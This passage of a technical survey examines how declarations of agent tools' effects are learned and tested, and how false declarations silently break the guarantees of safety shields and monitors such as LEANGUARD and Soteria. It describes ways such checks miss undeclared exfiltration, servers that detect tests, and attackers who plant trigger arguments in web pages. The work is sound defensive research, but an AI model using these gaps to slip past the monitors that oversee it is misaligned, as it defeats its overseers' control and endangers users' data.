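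The table gives F1 scores for preconditions and effects. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a score of 1 means a perfect match. The first four rows are averages, apparently over several models.

| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Risk label correct | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
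| The same with schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| The same with documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | – | 0.77 |
| Documentation and traces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | – | 0.74 |

Given schemas, models infer nearly all the preconditions correctly, presumably because most preconditions concern the information that a tool needs as input. Their inferences about effects get worse as they receive more text. *Contract2Tool* offers one explanation. Several models wrote that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the hand-written contract lists the identifier of a specific event, which the next tool needs. Both descriptions are reasonable, so part of the lost score comes from differences in wording. Traces help because they contain the variable that appeared after the call. They probably help less than the table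 suggests, since the rows with traces show only the strongest models.

*Contract2Tool* then uses the contracts to decide which tools an agent can see at each step. Contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation made the right next tool visible in 84.1% of 283 steps. With traces, the figure was 100%. Most of the traces come from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks, and the test also follows correct solutions, so the perfect score is weak evidence about calls in unfamiliar states.

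Four language models attempted 102 tasks. They completed 99.0% with hand-written contracts and 98.0% with learned contracts. With all 100 tools visible, they completed 77.5% and used about ten times as many tokens. The difference between hand-written and learned contracts comes entirely from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose success rate fell from 96% to 92%. These figures exclude a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, because it failed nearly every task even with hand-written contracts.

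These results show that learned contracts are useful for choosing tools, but not that the contracts are sound. An agent can complete its task if the contract names the output that the next step needs, even if it omits the tool's other effects. If a calendar search also sent each query to an advertising company, a contract that omitted this would lead to the same success rate. It would also get a perfect F1 score if the hand-written contract had the same omission. The benchmark's tools are also simulated, so they have none of the unexpected side effects that a shield has to guard against.

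F1 wouldn't measure safety even if the list of correct answers were complete, because it treats missed effects and false ones alike. If a tool has two real effects, a contract that lists only one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while a contract that lists both and adds two false ones has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both score 0.67, but only the second is safe as a list of may-effects. *Contract2Tool* itself recommends human review for risky actions such as sending and deleting.

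### Learning only what is safe to assume

Some methods for learning from execution records are designed to err in the safe direction. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider agents that can't afford a single failed action, such as tiny robots that deliver drugs inside the body. Such an agent can't experiment, so it has to learn from records of successful runs by someone else. The method uses two rules for each action *a*:

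> Preconditions(*a*) = all facts that held before every observed call of *a*
>
> Effects(*a*) = all facts that became true in at least one observed call of *a*

Here "a digest is queued" and "no digest is queued" both count as facts. The first rule keeps many conditions that the action doesn't need, since a fact may have held every time by coincidence. The learner drops a condition only after a call has succeeded when it didn't hold.

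Suppose again that `clear_session` works only if no other call is running. The learner isn't given this rule, but it has three traces and a record of whether private data is present, whether a digest is queued, and whether another call is running.

| Trace | Before the call | After the call | Preconditions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private data, no digest, no other call | No private data, otherwise unchanged | Private data, no digest, no other call |
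| 2 | No private data, no digest, no other call | Unchanged | No digest, no other call |
| 3 | No private data, digest queued, no other call | Unchanged | No other call |

From the first trace, the learner infers that the call can remove private data, but it allows the call only in the exact situation it has observed. The second trace shows that the call also succeeds when there is no private data, and the third shows that it succeeds with a digest in the queue. The learner keeps the condition "no other call is running" because every success it has observed met that condition, and in this case the call does require it.

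Stern and Juba prove that the learned model is safe, meaning that any action it allows is possible in reality and leads to exactly the state the model predicts. The preconditions are safe because the learned list includes every real one, since a real precondition must have held before every successful call.

The effects are less obvious, because the traces may never show some of them. From the second and third traces alone, the learner wouldn't learn that `clear_session` removes private data. But "no private data" would have held before every call in those traces, so the learner would keep it as a precondition. It would then allow the call only when there is no private data to remove, and its prediction that nothing changes would be correct. In general, an effect can remain hidden only if its result was already true before every observed call, and the learned preconditions then require that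 result to be true.

A model can fit the traces and still be unsafe. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, describe a model that has all the right effects but no preconditions. Such a model fits every record of successful calls but would allow `clear_session` while another call is running. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) tracks all the models that fit the traces and shows that the most pessimistic one has the safety property.

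The safety proof holds for any number of traces, even none, because an action without traces is never allowed. More traces make the model more permissive. Stern and Juba calculate how many are sufficient for the learned model to solve most tasks:

> *m* ≥ (2 ln *d* · |*A*| / ε) · (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*| / δ))

Here |*A*| is the number of actions, |*X*| is the number of state variables, and *d* is the largest number of values that a variable can take. With that many traces, the learner will, with probability at least 1 − δ, fail on at most a fraction ε of solvable tasks, provided the new tasks come from the same distribution as the traces. For five tools, three yes-or-no variables, and ε and δ both set to 5%, the formula gives about 1,480 traces.

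Far fewer traces can be enough in practice. Juba and colleagues tested their version on 12 standard planning problems and recovered the correct model from at most two traces each time. Their version learns one rule for all arguments of an action, so a trace of loading one package onto a truck also applies to other packages. For a tool such as `post_message`, traces with a few recipients could be enough to learn the rule for all recipients, as long as the recorded facts include whatever distinguishes a colleague from a stranger.

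A call that uses the same object for two arguments can be ambiguous. Suppose `merge_notes` takes two notes, and the only trace merges a note with itself and leaves it locked. The tool might lock the first note, the second or both. The method of Juba and colleagues then allows merging two different notes only if both are already locked. A later trace in which the second note stays unlocked would show that the tool locks only the first.

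### What the safety proof assumes

Juba and colleagues assume that actions are deterministic, that the record contains every relevant fact, and that each action has the same effects whenever its preconditions hold. They consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. Many tools violate at least one of them.

The last one fails if the real `clear_session` accepts every call but permanently removes the private data only when no other call is running. Given a fourth trace in which another call is running, there is no private data, and nothing changes, the learner would drop its last precondition and infer that `clear_session` always removes private data. A shield with this model would treat the session as clean after the call and allow `post_message`, even though the other call could have brought private data back.

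*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the method to effects that depend on the state. Its algorithm, Conditional-SAM, lists the conditions under which each effect might occur and forbids an action in any state where the traces don't determine its result. It would therefore not draw the wrong conclusion from the fourth trace. According to *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026), Conditional-SAM has to consider exponentially many hypotheses, so it may be practical only for small models.

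For tools on other people's servers, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that the record is complete. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a proxy that sits between client and server and records each call's arguments and results. The proxy works for any MCP server, but if the server also sends a copy of the arguments to another company, the proxy does not record it. A safe learner would infer from such a record that no tool ever sends anything out.

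For incomplete records, *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) computes the set of all action models compatible with the partial observations. But if nothing in the record depends on whether the server sends the copy, both possibilities stay in the set, and the shield has to assume the worse one.

A builder who can run the server locally can record more. Huang and colleagues start each server in an isolated container, send it hostile inputs and monitor its file operations and network connections at the operating-system level. This flagged all nine of their vulnerable servers, including the seven that the text search had missed. However, five of the JavaScript servers with different flaws received the same risk score of 60.7. The monitor may have recorded mostly what they all do at startup, so the builder would still have to work out which effects belong to which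 tool.

The assumption that tools are deterministic is false for any tool that sometimes fails. Only the first of the three traces tests whether `clear_session` removes private data. If it failed in one call out of a hundred, the learner would still receive the same three traces 99% of the time and would infer that the call always removes the data. More traces don't solve the problem, because the method can't represent a may-effect, which is an effect that occurs only some of the time.

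The method learns quickly because a single trace is enough to remove a precondition, but this also makes mistakes in the record dangerous. One false entry, such as a call marked as running after it had ended, can permanently remove a real precondition. Juba and colleagues believe their method could handle random errors if the error rate is known or the same for all facts, though the model would then be safe only with high probability. They think learning a safe model is impossible if the environment is also random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts.

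### Learning by experiment

In active automata learning, the learner chooses and runs its own sequences of calls instead of waiting for suitable traces. From the results it builds a finite automaton, a model with a fixed number of states and a transition for each call. Stern and Juba note that learning to predict a finite-state machine's output from given examples alone is believed to be computationally intractable. A learner that can choose its own experiments avoids much of this difficulty.

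The classic method is Dana Angluin's L* algorithm from 1987, which learns an automaton through two types of query. In a membership query, the learner asks for the result of one sequence of calls, which it can find out by running the sequence. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current automaton is correct for every sequence. If it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a sequence for which the automaton predicts the wrong result.

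Take a test system with two tools, `read_notes` and `clear_session`, where the learner can check after each sequence whether private data is present. Contrary to its declaration, this version of `clear_session` removes only the most recent result. L* proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the starting state and each single call. Private data is present only after `read_notes`, so there must be at least two states, "clean" and "private".
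2. It checks what each call does in "private". A second `read_notes` leaves private data present, and `clear_session` removes it.
3. Every sequence so far fits an automaton with two states, so the learner asks whether this automaton is correct.
4. The answer is a counterexample: after two calls to `read_notes` and one to `clear_session`, private data is still present.
5. The learner splits "private" into a state with one result and a state with two, and continues.

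Each counterexample adds at least one state. If the session holds at most ten results, the learner eventually produces the correct automaton, which has eleven states. If there is no limit, no finite automaton is correct, and the learner never finishes.

The guarantee that the final automaton is correct comes from the equivalence query. In theory, a teacher who knows the system answers this query, but real tools have no such teacher, since anyone who had a correct model wouldn't need to learn one. In practice, the learner runs a finite set of test sequences and accepts the automaton if all the results match its predictions. In the example, a learner that tested sequences of at most two calls would have accepted the two-state automaton, and the shield would have wrongly treated `clear_session` as removing everything.

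Longer tests check more of a tool's behavior, but no finite set of tests can prove the automaton correct. A tool could behave as predicted up to the length of the longest test and then do something else, for example because a log file is full. Random tests can only support a statistical bound on how often the automaton is wrong.

The tests can prove equivalence if the builder knows an upper limit on the number of states in the real system. The W-method, a standard way to choose the tests, starts from each state of the learned automaton and tries every sequence of up to *k* + 1 calls, where *k* is the number of extra states the real system may have. It follows each sequence with calls that tell the states apart. If the automaton has two states and the real system may have eleven, *k* is 9, so the method tries every sequence of up to ten calls. That makes 2,047 sequences from each state with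 two tools, and more than 12 million with five. The builder has to get the limit from another source, such as the tool's code.

Every experiment also has to start from the same state and may have real effects. A builder can reset a local test copy of a notes server thousands of times, but a payment service on another company's machine may offer no reset. Each experiment on the payment service could also move real money.

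## Contracts checked by testing

Learning a model by experiment takes many calls because the learner starts without a model. A builder who already has a declaration can use experiments for the easier task of trying to refute it. The declaration must then be a contract, which means it is precise enough for a program to decide after each call whether it held.

### The contract of `clear_session`

A contract consists of a precondition, a postcondition and a list of what the call may change. The postcondition must be true after a call that began with the precondition true. Both terms come from the logic Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct, in which {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. *ToolGate* puts a tool in place of C. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer built the idea into the programming language Eiffel and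 called it design by contract. The caller must ensure the precondition, the called routine must then ensure the postcondition, and the program can check both as it runs.

The list of permitted changes makes the frame condition explicit, so a tool that changes anything not on the list breaks the contract even if it satisfies the postcondition.

For the five-tool example, the contract of `clear_session` could look like this:

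| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | No other call is running whose result could still arrive in the session |
| Postcondition | The session contains no result labelled private, and nothing the model wrote after receiving one |
| May change | Messages in the session, by removing them |
| Must not change | Everything else: a queued digest stays queued, no file or database changes, and nothing leaves the system |
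| If the precondition is false, or the call returns an error | Private data may still be there or may come back; the limits on changes still apply |

The postcondition mentions the model's own text because the model may have repeated the notes in a summary. The last row covers calls that the shield can't rule out, for example when the host doesn't know whether another call is running.

### Snapshots before and after a call

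To test whether a tool is read-only, a tester starts a fresh copy of the environment and records everything in it that a program can read, such as files and database rows. The tester then calls the tool, records everything again and compares the two snapshots. Any difference shows that the tool is not read-only. If the tool is allowed to change something, every difference must be on the list of permitted changes, and the postcondition must hold in the later snapshot.

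Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, applied this method to the simulated tools of agent benchmarks. They wrote a contract for each tool, citing the documentation for each clause where there was any. For each precondition, a program then made one call that satisfied it and one that violated it. The documentation of `refuel_data`, a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line, requires the line to be active. When the program called it for a suspended line, the tool added 40 GB and created an $80 bill. The code that should have prevented this was present only as a comment.

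In AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change something don't behave as documented. According to the documentation for `cancel_calendar_event`, for example, a cancelled event no longer appears in the calendar, but both tools that list events still return it. A shield that relied on this must-effect would treat the event as gone.

The true number may well be higher than 5, because the program misses most faults. The researchers planted faults in real tools and examined 33 that the program had missed. In 29 cases the contract had a clause covering the fault, but no test call had revealed a change in behaviour. Finding calls that expose a fault was harder than writing the contract. Apart from `refuel_data`, the faulty tools they confirmed do less than documented. None does everything documented plus something undisclosed, which is the more dangerous fault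 for a shield.

The same researchers also varied one argument at a time to find arguments that have no effect. A builder could use this method to check whether a call with `dry_run` set leaves the files unchanged. The rule for ignored arguments can raise false alarms, since two values may legitimately have the same effect. It flagged two of five harmless cases, including a hotel booking whose date the tester had written with and without seconds.

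The tester has to compare the state before and after a call, because the tool's reply can be wrong. In MedAgentBench, a benchmark with simulated health records, every write returns a success message although no record changes. In a small test in *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a command ends with an error code but still changes a file. Another action in that test creates a file outside the watched source files, so a snapshot of only those files would not include it.

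Effects can also come too late for the snapshot. In *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026), a browser tool clicked a button on a test page that wrote to a database five seconds later. In all three trials the tool reported a successful click before the write, so a snapshot taken at that moment would have shown no change. A longer wait would catch this write, but no fixed wait is long enough for every tool. `queue_digest` poses the same problem because it delays sending.

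Snapshots reveal changes but not what a tool has read. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for reads by planting files with fake credentials outside the area a tool should need. Its main test counted a violation if a call made the contents appear in the server's response. The researchers then repeated the call in a sandbox, where it had to fail while a harmless call still worked. Starting from a catalogue of 21,097 MCP servers, they confirmed 150 violations. In Anthropic's Git server, `git_add` could stage a file from outside the repository, and a later call that lists staged changes returned the file's contents. Testing `git_add` alone would have missed this, since its reply contains no file text.

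The 150 cases don't give a failure rate, because the researchers tested only candidates whose code looked vulnerable. They also had to infer each tool's permitted area, partly with a language model, because the definitions rarely specify one.

None of these tests can detect a log kept by a third party, since such a log changes neither the user's files nor the tool's reply. No published study appears to have run snapshot tests of `readOnlyHint` on many MCP servers.

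### Calling a tool twice

To test idempotence, the tester calls the tool, takes a snapshot, repeats the call with the same arguments and takes another snapshot. The two should be equal. Comparing values may not be enough if the policy concerns the number of writes. The check in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) uses counters that increase with every row a write adds, changes or removes. These counters detect a repeated write even if the final values are the same, but they can't be used to check whether those values are right.

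Comparing final states also misses effects that were later reversed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that grade only the end of a task. If a tool charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the balance is correct, but the customer may have received two receipts. The tester can't see them because they are in the customer's mailbox.

Even a tool that passes the repetition test can cause trouble when a retry overlaps with the original call. Li distinguishes two conditions, in which *A*; *B* means that operation *A* runs and then *B*:

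> Repetition: *A*; *A* = *A*
>
> Late repetition: *A*; *B*; *A* = *A*; *B*

The repetition test covers only the first line. In the five-tool example, let *A* be `read_notes` and *B* be `clear_session`. Reading the notes twice leaves the session in the state "private", just as reading them once does. But suppose the host retries a slow `read_notes`, the retry succeeds, and the agent then clears the session. The result of the original call could then arrive and put private data back into a session that the shield has marked as clean. The precondition of `clear_session` excludes this case, but only if the host keeps a record that the original call is still running.

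Li found a related problem in `write_file`, a tool in the reference filesystem server that sets `idempotentHint` to true. To replace a file, the tool empties it, then writes the new text. Li paused a call just before it emptied the file, let a retry finish, and resumed the original call. The file was correct after the retry, then empty, then correct again. This happened in all three runs without a safeguard, and a tester who looked only at the final state would have passed the tool every time. When a newer write came between the two attempts, the texts could mix. An old call writing "AO" turned the newer text "B-EXPANDED" into "AOEXPANDED".

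Li points out that these results don't make the hint false, since it concerns repeated calls, not overlapping ones. A builder who needs a guarantee about overlapping calls has to put it in the contract and test it separately. Li picked six components from four code repositories and could run five of them, all on one Windows machine. The tests therefore show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

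### Random sequences against a small model

A fault may need several calls to appear. Property-based testing searches for such faults by generating test cases at random and checking that a stated property holds in each. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced it in 2000 with QuickCheck, a program for testing code in the language Haskell. For tools, the property can be that the server behaves as a small model predicts:

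1. The builder writes the model. For a shield, this can be the abstraction itself.
2. A program generates a random sequence of calls with random arguments.
3. It runs each call on a test server and checks that the resulting state is one of those the model lists.
4. If it isn't, the program removes calls and simplifies arguments for as long as the failure persists, and reports the shortest sequence it finds.

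Step 3 checks the soundness condition directly, one transition at a time.

The faulty `clear_session` described earlier removes only the most recent result, so the fault appears only after two calls to `read_notes`. If the program chooses between these two tools with equal probability, a sequence of three calls exposes the fault one time in eight, and a sequence of ten exposes it about 77% of the time. With all five tools to choose from, the figure for ten calls falls to about 25%, but a hundred such sequences would still almost certainly find the fault.

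The method detects only mistakes about facts the model records. If the model doesn't record whether a tool's developer keeps a copy of the arguments, no sequence of calls can contradict it on that point.

A language model can also write the properties. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes Agentic-PBT, a set of instructions that directs a coding agent to read a program's code and documentation, derive properties, and test them. When the agent judges a failure to be a false alarm, it revises the test and may weaken the property. A shield builder would then have to weaken the declaration to match. Otherwise, the tests would pass while the shield still relied on the original claim.

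Most existing tests of MCP software check how it implements the protocol, not whether its tools behave as labeled. According to *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026), the official conformance suite validates protocol messages, and a tool called mcp-statecheck compares the messages that randomly generated sequences produce. *MCPGuard* (2026) checks the protocol's development kits for departures from the specification. A server could pass all three and still delete files with a tool it labels read-only.

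### What a clean test run supports

Suppose each test fails with probability *p* and the tests are independent. Then *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001. A proof needs the rate to be zero. How much a rate this small matters over a long run depends on the number of calls.

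The bound is easy to overstate. If the tester divides the 3,000 tests equally among five tools, each tool gets 600 and its bound rises to 0.005. For all five bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must be about 0.008. Calls in the same sequence aren't independent, since an early call can affect all the later ones. If the 3,000 calls make up 300 sequences of ten, the tester should count 300 tests, which gives a bound of 0.01 on the share of sequences that fail.

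The bound also applies only to calls drawn in the same way as the test calls. Suppose a tool has a hidden branch that runs for one argument in a million. The probability that 3,000 random tests find it is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%

The tester would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of finding the branch. An attacker who knows the argument that triggers it can put that argument in a web page and try to get the agent to use it, and one call is enough. The failure rate during an attack could therefore be close to 100% even though the bound from testing is correct. If the code is available, reading it is a much better way to find such a branch.

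Running more tests from a fixed set doesn't help if the set lacks the call that would expose a fault. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a tool's responses to a set of test calls and later repeated a random selection to check that the tool was still the same. In one experiment, two altered tools gave the original responses to every call in the set but corrupted the calls an agent made. The check accepted both tools every time, however many test calls it drew.

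### Test accounts and later versions

A tool may behave differently in production than it did in the test. A test account at a payment service usually moves no real money, so it can't confirm what a production call does. An account with few permissions may get an error where an administrator's call would delete a project. The operating system can matter too. On Windows, the `mv` tool fails when the destination exists, so it would pass a test for lost files there, even though it silently overwrites the destination on Linux and macOS, according to a comment in its code.

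A dishonest developer can also program a server to detect a test, for instance by the account name or a planted file, and behave well only then. Chen and colleagues make this harder by keeping their choice of test calls secret. But their method compares only responses, so it can't detect data the server sends elsewhere.

A test result is also valid only for the version the tester ran. Chen and colleagues repeated their test calls eleven times over eleven weeks on 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers. The responses of seven tools changed even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers. A changed response is a good reason to test the tool again, though it doesn't prove that a declared effect has changed.

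As *MCP-38* (2026) notes, the protocol has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool's implementation hasn't changed since the user approved it. For a local server, the builder can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the installed files, and repeat the tests whenever the hash changes. The hash has to cover the libraries the server uses, and it won't detect changes in code that the server loads from the network while running. For a remote server, the builder can only repeat the tests regularly, and the server may change between rounds.

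### Checking contracts on live calls

The host can also check contracts while the agent works, testing the precondition before it forwards a call and the postcondition after the result arrives. If the precondition is false, the host can block the call. These checks apply to the production account, the current version and the arguments the agent chose, so they avoid several weaknesses of testing in advance.

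The host, however, discovers a failed postcondition only after the tool has acted. If `get_weather` has sent private data to another company, a check can raise an alarm and stop the agent from using the tool again, but it can't bring the data back. The proof in *ToolGate* reflects this limit, since it shows that a result satisfying the postcondition leaves the system's own record consistent but does not cover changes outside that record.

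For must-effects, a check after the call can be almost as good as a reliable declaration. Suppose the builder doesn't trust `clear_session` to remove the private data and declares the removal only as a may-effect. When the agent calls the tool in "private", the possible results are "clean" and "private", both of which are in the winning region. The host then searches the session and reports the actual result to the shield. The shield allows the same 12 of 15 pairs as with the full declaration, and if the removal fails, the agent only has to call `clear_session` again. This works because the host owns the session and can inspect all of it.

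Checking whether a tool call took effect is less reliable when the host has to ask the server. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* found that agents did worse with a status query that couldn't yet show delayed effects than with no query at all, because they trusted its answer. A shield should therefore treat "not found" as unknown until the server's developer guarantees how soon an effect becomes visible.

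A contract can also help the host decide what to do when a reply never arrives. Li compared three rules on nine tasks each. In every task, the original call had succeeded but its reply was lost. Retrying whenever the tool was idempotent completed all nine tasks but got a wrong result in three. Waiting for the original reply completed none. The third rule continued only if the contract satisfied the late-repetition condition. It completed six tasks correctly and stopped with the outcome uncertain in the other three.

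*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking whether a call has taken effect before retrying it, and attaching an identifier so the service can recognise a repeat. If the service doesn't support such identifiers, two attempts can still both succeed within a short window. The host computes the identifier from the agent, the type of action, its content and a time interval, so two identical payments that the user intended within one interval would count as one.

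Checking that nothing else has changed is harder in production than in a test, because other people and programs alter the same files and databases. A difference between two snapshots may have nothing to do with the call. To prevent a forbidden change, the check has to run during the call. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues combine analysis of a tool's code with a sandbox that applies policy checks during execution. Such a sandbox can block a network connection before any data leaves, whereas a postcondition can only show afterwards that the connection took place.

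## How a wrong declaration breaks the guarantee

The theorem behind a shield guarantees that no shielded run breaks the rule if the abstraction is sound and the other four premises hold. A false declaration makes the abstraction unsound, so the theorem, though still valid, no longer guarantees anything about the real tools. The shield still solves its game, finds a winning region and approves calls that lead into it, but the runs it approves can now break the rule.

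The shield gives no warning when a declaration is wrong. It works out the current abstract state from the declared effects of earlier calls and checks the next call against the same declarations, so it has no independent information that could reveal the error. *LEANGUARD* makes a similar dependence explicit. It guarantees that the agent cannot cause a forbidden transition as long as the guard's observations match the real environment and every consequential call passes through the guard.

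According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a builder gets a shield's hard guarantee by supplying an environment model, which a language-model agent typically has only implicitly. Declarations of what tools do make that model explicit, but the model runs just as smoothly when the declarations are false.

Some systems can detect a wrong declaration during a run. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, and a program verifies it against the policy and a contract for each tool before any tool runs. During the run, a monitor compares each tool's result with the postcondition in its contract. If they don't match, the monitor aborts the run, because the contracts are unsound and the verification of the plan can't be trusted.

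But these postconditions cover only a tool's output, so a tool that also sent data somewhere undeclared would still pass. A language model drafts the contracts from the tools' argument types and documentation, and people then validate the drafts against the policy. This validation is unlikely to reveal an effect that the documentation omits. He et al. report no violations in 207 tasks with any of four models. However, they count only recorded calls that break a contract or a policy specification, so this result is not evidence that the tools had no undeclared effects.

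Declarations can be wrong in several ways, which mislead the shield differently.

| Error | What is wrong | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing may-effect | The call can do something that the declaration omits | Allows a call that it should block |
| False must-effect | A change declared as certain may not happen | Records a state that the session isn't in |
| Missing precondition | The declared effects depend on an unstated condition | Records a wrong state whenever the condition is false |
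| Wrong scope | The declared effects hold for only some of the calls or resources they cover | Judges the other calls by the wrong entry |
| No provision for a lost reply | The call ends without a reply, and the declaration doesn't cover this | Has to guess the state |

### An undeclared report to an analytics company

The policy in the five-tool example is that nothing leaves the system while private data is in the session. Suppose `get_weather` is declared to send nothing, and could work that way because the forecasts are stored on the user's machine. But the real tool also reports every query to an analytics company.

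Shi and colleagues give a similar example. The tool's description mentions only a weather query, but its code also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query as an analytics event. The developer may consider these extra actions harmless, for example because they help with later recommendations.

| Step | Call | State according to the shield | Real state |
|---|---|---|---|
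| 1 | `read_notes` | private | private |
| 2 | `get_weather` for Lisbon | private | **violated** |
| 3 | `clear_session` | clean | violated |

The shield's record of this run lists three permitted calls and ends in "clean", although the second call broke the policy. The harm is small if the user typed "Lisbon", but the model might instead have taken the city from a note about a hospital appointment there.

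With a true declaration, the shield would block `get_weather` in "private" and allow the other 11 pairs as before. The winning region would be the same. The omission therefore makes one of the table's 15 verdicts wrong, and it does harm only when the agent calls `get_weather` while private data is present. After `clear_session` removes the notes, weather calls comply with the policy again, even though they still send data to the analytics company.

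A missing may-effect does more damage if it changes a fact that the abstraction records. If the forecast also included details from the user's profile, a weather call in the "clean" state would bring private data into the session without the shield recording it. The shield would then base every later decision on the wrong state, as it does after a false must-effect.

### A session that only looks empty

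Now suppose `get_weather` behaves as declared, but `clear_session` clears only the display. The user sees an empty window, but the notes remain in the conversation that the host passes to the model.

| Step | Call | State according to the shield | Real state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_notes` | private | private |
| 2 | `clear_session` | clean | **private** |
| 3 | `post_message` | clean | **violated** |

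With a true declaration, the shield would allow the same 12 pairs of state and tool, because a call that changes nothing is safe in all three states. All 15 verdicts are therefore right. The only wrong entry is the next state for `clear_session` in "private", which is listed as "clean" but should be "private".

This single entry can make the shield's decisions wrong for the rest of the run. After step 2, the shield treats the session as clean and allows all five tools, although in the real state it should block `post_message` and `queue_digest`. If the agent calls `clear_session` once and then posts 20 messages, all 20 go out while the notes are still present. Anyone investigating the leak would probably start with the tool that sent the messages, even though it behaves exactly as declared.

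The error can also spread to the other fact. If the agent calls `queue_digest` after step 2, the shield records "queued", but the real state is "both", in which the system can send the notes without another call. The shield would then block `read_notes` to keep private data out of the digest, although the notes are already there.

The shield does not correct the mistake. The recorded state becomes right again only by accident, for example if the agent calls `read_notes` a second time before it posts anything. It then stays right until the next call to `clear_session`.

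How long such an error lasts depends on where the shield gets its state. Anand and colleagues describe a shield that tracks its position in the game from the executed calls and their outcomes. That position determines which calls count as unsafe. A language model helps by interpreting the tools' outputs. If a tool reported success without doing its work, the shield could move to the wrong position and judge later calls from there.

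*LEANGUARD* instead takes a new snapshot of the application's data before each decision. Such a guard would detect at the next call that the notes were still there, if the snapshot covered the conversation and not just the display.

### Preconditions, scope and lost replies

A must-effect can hold in every test and still fail in use because the declaration omits a precondition. Suppose `clear_session` deletes the messages in a session the user owns, but only hides them from the user in a session shared by a colleague. A builder who tests it in their own sessions will see it work every time. In a shared session, the shield will make the same mistake as in the second trace.

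The scope of a declaration is the set of calls and resources it applies to. Suppose the builder splits `post_message` into two abstract actions, one for internal recipients and one for external ones, and treats every address at the company's domain as internal. One of these addresses is a mailing list with outside subscribers. Both declarations are correct for the recipients the builder had in mind, but a message to the list counts as internal, so the shield allows it in "private".

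A description can also understate what a tool can do. One real tool in the study by Shi and colleagues is described as executing SQL queries "safely" on a salary database, but its code runs any SQL command without checking it and makes the changes permanent. A builder who assumed that "safely" ruled out deletions would let the agent delete salary records.

A lost reply can break the guarantee even when the declaration is correct. Trofimov and Novikov distinguish what happened from what the host knows. The call either took effect or it didn't, and "unknown" describes only the host's knowledge. Suppose `queue_digest` times out in "clean". If the shield assumes that the call failed, it stays in "clean" and lets the agent read the notes. If the call in fact queued the digest, the real state after that read is "both", and the system can send the notes.

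Assuming success would be safe here, because every call the shield allows in "queued" is also safe in "clean". For `clear_session`, assuming success is dangerous. If that call times out in "private" and the shield assumes the notes are gone, the agent can post them. Neither assumption is safe for all tools, so a builder has to choose between them for each tool.

Databases have long had protocols for resolving an uncertain outcome. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an independent tool doesn't take part in one, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool provides a way to find out. The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision added an experimental feature called tasks, in which the server returns a handle that the client can use to check later how a call ended. But the reply containing the handle can also get lost, which leaves the client with the same uncertainty about its initial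 request.

*LEANGUARD* records each approved call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use operation, such as a payment, while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. This prevents a double payment but doesn't establish whether the first payment went through.

### How quickly small error rates add up

Some departures from a declaration happen at random, for example when a tool occasionally fails to delete something. Let *e* be an upper limit on the probability that the next call has an outcome the model doesn't list, whatever has happened so far. For a run of *T* calls, adding up the limits gives:

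> Probability of at least one unlisted outcome ≤ *e* + *e* + … + *e* = *Te*

This holds even if the calls aren't independent. With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 200, the probability is at most 20%. If the calls were independent and each had exactly this error rate, it would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, so the bound is close. At 1,000 calls, the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative, while the probability for independent calls is 63%.

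The probability of a violation is also at most *Te* if the other premises hold, because a violation then requires at least one unlisted outcome. It may be much lower, since many unlisted outcomes have nothing to do with the policy. However, *Te* doesn't limit how many violations follow once the shield has a wrong state. If the first unlisted outcome is equally likely to occur at any point in a run, on average about half the run remains after it.

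To keep the risk for 200 calls below 1%, the builder would need an *e* of at most 0.00005, or one unlisted outcome in 20,000 calls. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 independent tests without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule.

A rate per call is less useful for errors that are always present. A weather tool that reports every query departs from its declaration on every call, so *e* is 1 for that tool however reliable the others are. For such errors, a more useful measure is the probability that a set of tools includes a faulty one.

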